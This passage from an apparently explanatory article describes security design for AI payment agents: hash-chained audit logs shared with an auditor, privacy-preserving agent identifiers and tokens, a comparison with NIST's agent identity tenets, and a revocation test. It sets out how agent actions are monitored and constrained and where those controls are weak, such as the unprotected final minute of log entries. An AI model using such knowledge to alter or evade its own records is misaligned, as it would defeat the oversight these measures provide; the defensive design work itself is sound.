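But an attacker who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, and deleting the newest entries leaves no mismatch. To guard against both, the payment system can send its latest hash every minute to someone outside its control, such as an auditor. Any later version of the log has to agree with the saved hashes, so an attacker can alter at most the last minute of entries without detection.

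A hash chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the payment system wrote it, or reveal an event the system never recorded. The company should compare separate logs to check for these problems. If the bank has a record of a payment that is missing from the payment system's log, either the log is incomplete or somebody reached the bank by another route. The agents should have no write access to any of these logs.

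### The person behind the agent

A record that identifies every agent and its user helps auditors, but it can also expose the user. Flanagan objects that services could use agents' identifiers to connect what one person does in different places. People use agents to manage an illness, find out whether they can afford to retire, or look for work without telling their employer.

An agent's requests can reveal more about a person than their own browsing would. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a secret job interview. The airline needs to know the dates and perhaps the medical requirement. If the agent passes on its whole task as proof of what the user authorised, the airline also learns about the interview.

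The invoice run is less sensitive, but the bank and a credit-checking service could still compare notes on clerk-204 if both received that identifier. The company has several remedies:

- It can give each service a different identifier for the clerk. The authorization server could compute it as a keyed hash of her employee number and the service's name. The bank would see the same value on every run, but couldn't match it with the credit-checking service's value.
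- It can leave out facts that the service doesn't need. The bank has to know that the company approved a payment, but not the clerk's department or the prompt.
- It can use opaque tokens, which are random strings without readable contents. Kasselman and colleagues recommend these where a token would otherwise reveal too much. The service asks the authorization server what the token permits and receives only the facts it needs.

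Opaque tokens also make revocation easy, because the service already checks them with the server. But these checks show the server where and when the agent uses each token. This hardly matters for a company's own payments, but it is a serious privacy risk if one large identity provider handles the personal agents of millions of people.

Giving every instance a new identifier prevents a service from linking the instances only if they share no other identifying details. If 40 short-lived agents present the same user identifier or personal client URL, a service can still link them all to one person.

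Privacy rules may also require the company to delete the clerk's name from old records, which would break the hash chain. The company can avoid this by keeping her name in a separate table and putting only a hash in the log. The hash must include a long random value, also stored in that table, because an outsider could otherwise hash every employee number and compare the results. When the company deletes her row from the table, the log stays intact but can no longer be linked to her.

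### Checking the design against NIST's tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten tenets. Harold Booth wrote them with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE, drawing on more than 600 responses to the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet.

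The left column below follows Biometric Update's summary, and its rows don't match the ten tenets one to one. The verdicts in the right column are judgements based on the standards, not NIST's assessment.

| What the tenets call for | In the invoice design | Do current standards provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity, separate from people and other systems | Each payer has its own identifier and key | Partly. SPIFFE can do this inside the company, but the OAuth method for identifying instances is still a draft |
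| Others can trace the agent to whoever launched it | Tokens contain the chain of actors, and the harness records who started whom | Partly. Token exchange can record the chain, but ways to verify each step are still drafts |
| Access is minimal | Each payer may pay one supplier up to €500 | Partly. A standard exists for writing such permissions, but none for working them out from a task |
| Access is temporary | Tokens last about three minutes | Yes, although they end at a fixed time and not when the task ends |
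| Others can revoke access | The authorization server notifies the services | Partly. The messages have a standard, but services don't have to subscribe |
| People take part when the stakes are high | The clerk approves unusual payments | Partly. The existing approval protocol doesn't suit requests in the middle of a task |
| Permission is separate from what the agent decides to try, and access decisions are deterministic | Ordinary code in the payment system applies the limits | Yes |
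| The agent can't alter the record of its actions | The payment system keeps a hash-chained log and sends hashes to an auditor | Partly. Hash chains are well established, but agents' records have no common format |

NIST wants organisations to combine the tenets and warns that "guardrails alone are insufficient". This warning fits the fraudster's €480 payment, which the payment system stops by checking the account number.

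NIST plans to build example systems in its laboratory and publish a practice guide. The company can test revocation, its weakest row, before the guide comes out. It can start a payer in the bank's test system, revoke the payer after 30 seconds, and have the harness keep sending one-cent payments with the old token. The time from revocation to the last accepted payment shows how long a thief could have kept using the token.
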